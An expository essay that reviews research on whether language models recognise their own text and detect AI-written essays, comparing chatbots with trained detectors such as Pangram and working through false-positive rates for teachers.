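A model's answer to "did you write this?" is a separate prediction, made after the text has ended. It depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that point, which need not depend on how certain the model was earlier in the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the connection in a related task. They wrote the first few words of Llama 3.1's reply themselves, then asked the model whether someone had done so. It could often tell. Altering its internal states along the directions that represent surprise and entropy did not change its answer, but altering the other directions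 reversed it.

The model was comparing the reply with a plan it had formed while reading the question. For example, if the user only asked it to think of a food, an opening about haggis would not match what it had been about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found signs of a similar check in Claude Opus 4.1, but stressed that such abilities are highly unreliable. When an essay is pasted in, the model has no earlier plan to compare it with.

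Some models can also recognise their own messages in a conversation by the label on them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put identical text in messages labelled as the model's, the user's or the system's. Qwen3.8-27B put the probability that the author was "you" at 77% when the text had the model's label and at most 7% when it had another label. Seven of the 25 models they tested recognised their messages in this way. The label doesn't help a model recognise its own writing in an essay that a teacher pastes in, because the essay carries the user's label whoever wrote it.

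Editing a model's internal states can help it recognise its own writing. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models whose accuracy averaged between 39% and 49% when they judged one text at a time. The researchers used labelled examples to find patterns in the models' internal states that separated each model's own text from text by others, then edited those states so that the model's answers followed the patterns. Average accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. The method works much like a trained detector built into the model, and it requires access to internal states, which chat interfaces don't provide.

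### The right lab and the wrong model

By late 2026 the strongest models could infer a good deal about where a machine-written text came from. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then gave five models one text at a time and asked for the developer, the model family and the exact version, with no list to choose from. All the texts were machine-written, so the results don't show how often a model would mistake a student's essay for another model's work, which the researchers tested separately.

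Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. Both results are far better than any Bai and colleagues found a year earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol, however, was right for only 59% of texts from these three labs. On texts from the other eight labs, Opus 5.5 was right 20% of the time and Fable 5.2 35%.

Opus 5.5 named the exact model for 5.8% of all texts. It was right about half the time for the three models released before mid-2025 and never for the 24 released in 2026. Fable 5.2 was right for one of 1,792 texts from the 2026 models. Both usually named an older model from the same lab.

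A stored memory of past outputs would not produce these results. Opus 5.5 recognised the lab behind texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, two models that other companies released after it. Opus 5.5 had not written those texts, and they did not exist when Anthropic trained it. It could still have learned how earlier GPT and Gemini models write, since much of their output is on the web, and a new model tends to resemble its predecessors. That would also explain why it names the predecessor. The version numbers are missing partly because a model can't name a release that its training data never mentioned.

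The reasons the models gave also concerned style. They associated GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before "and" in lists, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with strings of adjectives and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. These explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer, but the mistakes also suggest that the models relied on style. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output, which would pass on Claude's habits. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, an earlier release with fewer of those habits, to Moonshot.

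## The case that current models detect AI text as well as trained detectors

A teacher usually wants to know whether any machine wrote an essay, and a model may be able to judge that even if it can't recognise its own writing. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues tested whether models could do this, and also whether they could tell which lab had produced a text. They concluded that the best models now match Pangram, a commercial trained detector, at detecting AI text.

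### One prompt and 36,427 documents

The researchers combined 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. They ran ten models with the same zero-shot prompt and no web access, and kept the 36,427 documents for which all ten gave an answer. Each model estimated, from 0 to 1, how much of a document's ideas (what its author decided to say) AI had produced, and separately how much of its prose (the words). The researchers counted an estimate of 0.5 or more as an "AI" verdict. The models also had to quote their evidence and explain it, which improved accuracy.

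Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts whose human authorship the researchers trusted, and Pangram flagged none.

Carbon's likelihood ratio on these texts is over 9,000, compared with about 1.05 for GPT-4 on TuringBench in 2023. The exact figure is imprecise because it depends on a single false positive. If Carbon's true false-positive rate were 0.05%, about five times the observed rate, roughly one in twenty samples of this size would still contain at most one false positive. At that rate, the likelihood ratio would still be near 2,000.

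Desai and colleagues also tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. The sample covered all four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose, and each combination counted equally. A model that always gave the same answer about the prose would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 55%, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%.

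Because the datasets are public, the models may have seen some of the texts in training. The researchers tested them on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also replaced every year mentioned in 190 documents with 2026, in case the models were treating old texts as human. For three of the strongest models, this changed no more than four of the 190 verdicts, about as many as changed when the same prompt was run twice.

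Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* page describes an evaluation from September 2026 that used private texts instead. The company, which tests AI models, took 247 human-written documents and had AI rewrite them with prompts designed to keep each author's voice. It then ran language models and specialised detectors on all 494 texts. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a balanced accuracy of 98.38%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 95.75%.

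Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that a detector classifies correctly. With equal numbers of each, Opus 5.5's score means eight errors in 494 texts. Its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all eight errors were on AI rewrites, to 3.2%, if all were on human texts. The overall score is impressive, but a teacher couldn't use it to work out how often Opus 5.5 would wrongly flag a student's own writing.

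### Polished prose, open models and recent news

Models did worst on texts where a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose. The rates below are how often each detector labelled the prose as AI in Desai and colleagues' 860-document sample.

| Detector | Entirely human texts | Entirely AI texts | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.4% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
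| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.4% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.4% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 96.5% | not scored |

Some of the misses in the last column are hardly mistakes. The researchers counted a human text as AI prose if a model had edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these texts.

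Whether a polished essay breaks the rules may depend on who had the ideas. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that judges a document's ideas. It first reduces the document to an outline of paraphrased points, so the detector gets little help from the wording. When models wrote from increasingly detailed human plans, the share of texts that IdeaLens flagged fell from 95% to 7%, while Pangram 4 still flagged 92%. Both results make sense, because the texts expressed human ideas in a model's wording.

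General-purpose models can make this distinction too. On Desai and colleagues' full collection, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified the source of the ideas 90% of the time, and IdeaLens did so 87% of the time. The models differed much more on 50 stories that people had written in their own words from AI-generated plans. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%.

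The two models in the table with the lowest detection rates on AI text, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. DeepSeek's likelihood ratio is about 6 on texts written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, and it would wrongly flag roughly one human writer in seven as AI. A school that chose it because it was cheap would get much less reliable verdicts than those in the headline results.

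Recent news also caused more disagreement. The researchers collected 1,000 articles published after the release of every model in that test. They could not confirm who had written the articles, so they compared the models' answers with Pangram's labels. The models agreed with Pangram on 93–98% of the articles and flagged 0.5–5% of those it labeled human. Carbon had the lowest rate, about four of 812 articles, but this was still about 50 times its rate on the older texts. Some of the flagged articles may be AI text that Pangram missed, since newer models could have written them.

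### Exposure to AI writing

The models behind ChatGPT in 2023 learned mostly from text written before ChatGPT existed, so they had seen little AI writing. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs tested whether this explains why they failed to detect it. Models judged 100 passages, 50 written by people and 50 AI imitations of those passages, answering in one word and, where possible, without reasoning first. GPT-3.5 scored 49% and GPT-4 52%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, scored about 70%, and by early 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic scored over 90%.

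n8programs then repeated the test with labelled examples in the prompt. With four human and four AI passages to learn from, GPT-4 rose from 52% to 85%. It evidently had the ability to tell the two kinds apart, but did not know beforehand what AI writing looked like.

A harder test gave a similar result. It used 763 human and 763 AI passages that another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, had misjudged twice. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% and the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9%. With eight human and eight AI examples, they scored 96.2% and 93.8%, so the examples closed most of the gap between them.

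Exposure is a plausible explanation for these gains, but the examples may also have corrected label bias by showing the model where to set the threshold between human and AI text, as well as what to look for. Either lack of exposure or label bias could have produced GPT-4's overall score of 52%.

More recent training data contain a lot of AI writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the text in a filtered web collection from August 2026 was AI-generated. They also found a correlation of 0.94 between detection accuracy and general ability across 61 models. This doesn't show whether ability or exposure to AI text mattered more, because newer models tend to have more of both.

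Pangram was involved in both studies. It paid for n8programs' use of the models, its chief executive suggested the idea, and the passages came from one of its datasets. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram, which also gave credits to the project. Pangram sells a detector, so it has little to gain from the finding that chatbots do as well, but it benefits when researchers treat its product as the standard. Neither connection applies to GPT-4's poor results in 2023, which other researchers had already found.

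### The Granta case

In May 2026, the literary magazine Granta showed Claude a story and asked whether it was AI-generated, much as the Texas instructor had used a chatbot three years earlier. The story was one of the winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which Granta publishes on its website but its editors do not choose. People had speculated that AI wrote part of it.

Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, described the exchange in a public statement. Claude answered at length and concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also pointed to a few passages that didn't fit this conclusion, because they contained the kind of unusual details that models struggle to produce unprompted. Claude suggested that if the story had a human core, it was in those passages.

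Rausing did not treat the answer as proof. She wrote that nobody yet knew whether AI had been involved, and that perhaps nobody ever would. She said Claude's criticism might also reflect AI bias. Granta kept the story online while waiting for the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, to reach a conclusion.

Many people mocked the magazine as naive. The accusation of misconduct against the author did not hold up, and the story later took the overall prize.

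Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early, because models released later in the year could do what it had asked of Claude. Their experiment supports this as a general point about the technology, but the Granta case doesn't. Claude's verdict was confident, and the outcome went against it. The verdict was also hard to disprove, because "not produced unaided" could mean that a model wrote the whole text or corrected one sentence, and Claude could attribute any passage that seemed human to the author. Granta had no false-positive rate for Claude on literary fiction, so it could not know how far to trust the verdict.

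### Trained detectors and watermarks

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) showed how an institution might choose the threshold for a trained detector. The institution first decides what share of human texts it is willing to flag, then sets the threshold to stay below that limit and checks how much AI text the detector still catches.

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open one based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and matching passages from each of four AI models. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. It was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. The open detector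 often ranked texts no better than chance, so training a model to detect AI text does not guarantee that it will do so well. Jabarian and Imas declared no financial interest in the results, which makes their study a useful check on those that Pangram supported.

Even good detectors miss more AI text when a model imitates a particular writer. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, gave three models five passages by each of 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the author's style. It also had the models write on the same topics from a basic prompt. The same three commercial detectors then judged 297 passages of each kind, plus 495 human-written passages of about 500 words.

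| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Scientific writing was the hardest to judge. Pangram missed a quarter of the scientific imitations, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. If it had counted those verdicts as detections, Pangram would have missed 6% of all the imitations instead of 10%.

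A student could give a chatbot five old essays and ask for a new one in the same style. Nobody has tested the latest chatbots on Epoch AI's passages, so it isn't clear whether they would do better than the detectors. Opus 5.5's result in the Vals AI evaluation is encouraging, since the prompts were also meant to preserve the author's voice. But the models in that evaluation were rewriting existing texts, which is a different task from writing a new piece.

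Chatbots are cheaper than trained detectors. Desai and colleagues calculated that checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words would cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram at standard prices. A chatbot can also quote the passages that led to its verdict, which gives a teacher something to discuss with the student. However, the researchers got the results with their own detailed prompt, and a teacher who types a one-line question may get less accurate answers.

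A watermark test checks for a planted signal, so asking a model to imitate a student's style would not defeat it. But n8programs notes that the test works only on text from systems that add the watermark. A chatbot or a trained detector can judge text from any source, including an open model that a student runs at home without a watermark.

### A thousand essays

Suppose again that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. A model that detects 97% of the AI-written essays correctly flags 97. The number of innocent students it accuses depends on its false-positive rate.

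GPT-5.5 with reasoning had the best result on n8programs' hard test, with a false-positive rate of 4.59%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 41 of the 900 students who wrote their own essays, and 70% of its flags would be correct. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary essays because the test contained only passages that had already fooled another model. At Carbon's rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about one student in every eleven batches of this size.

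Carbon's false positive rate on recent news, 0.5%, is between these. At that rate, four or five students would be falsely accused, and about 96% of flags would be correct. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would do far worse. At its measured rates, it would catch about 90 of the AI essays but wrongly flag 130 students.

The differences grow when cheating is rare. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, a model with a 4.59% false-positive rate would flag about 10 AI essays and 45 human ones, so more than four in five flagged students would be innocent. With a rate of 0.01%, about 99% of the flags would be correct.
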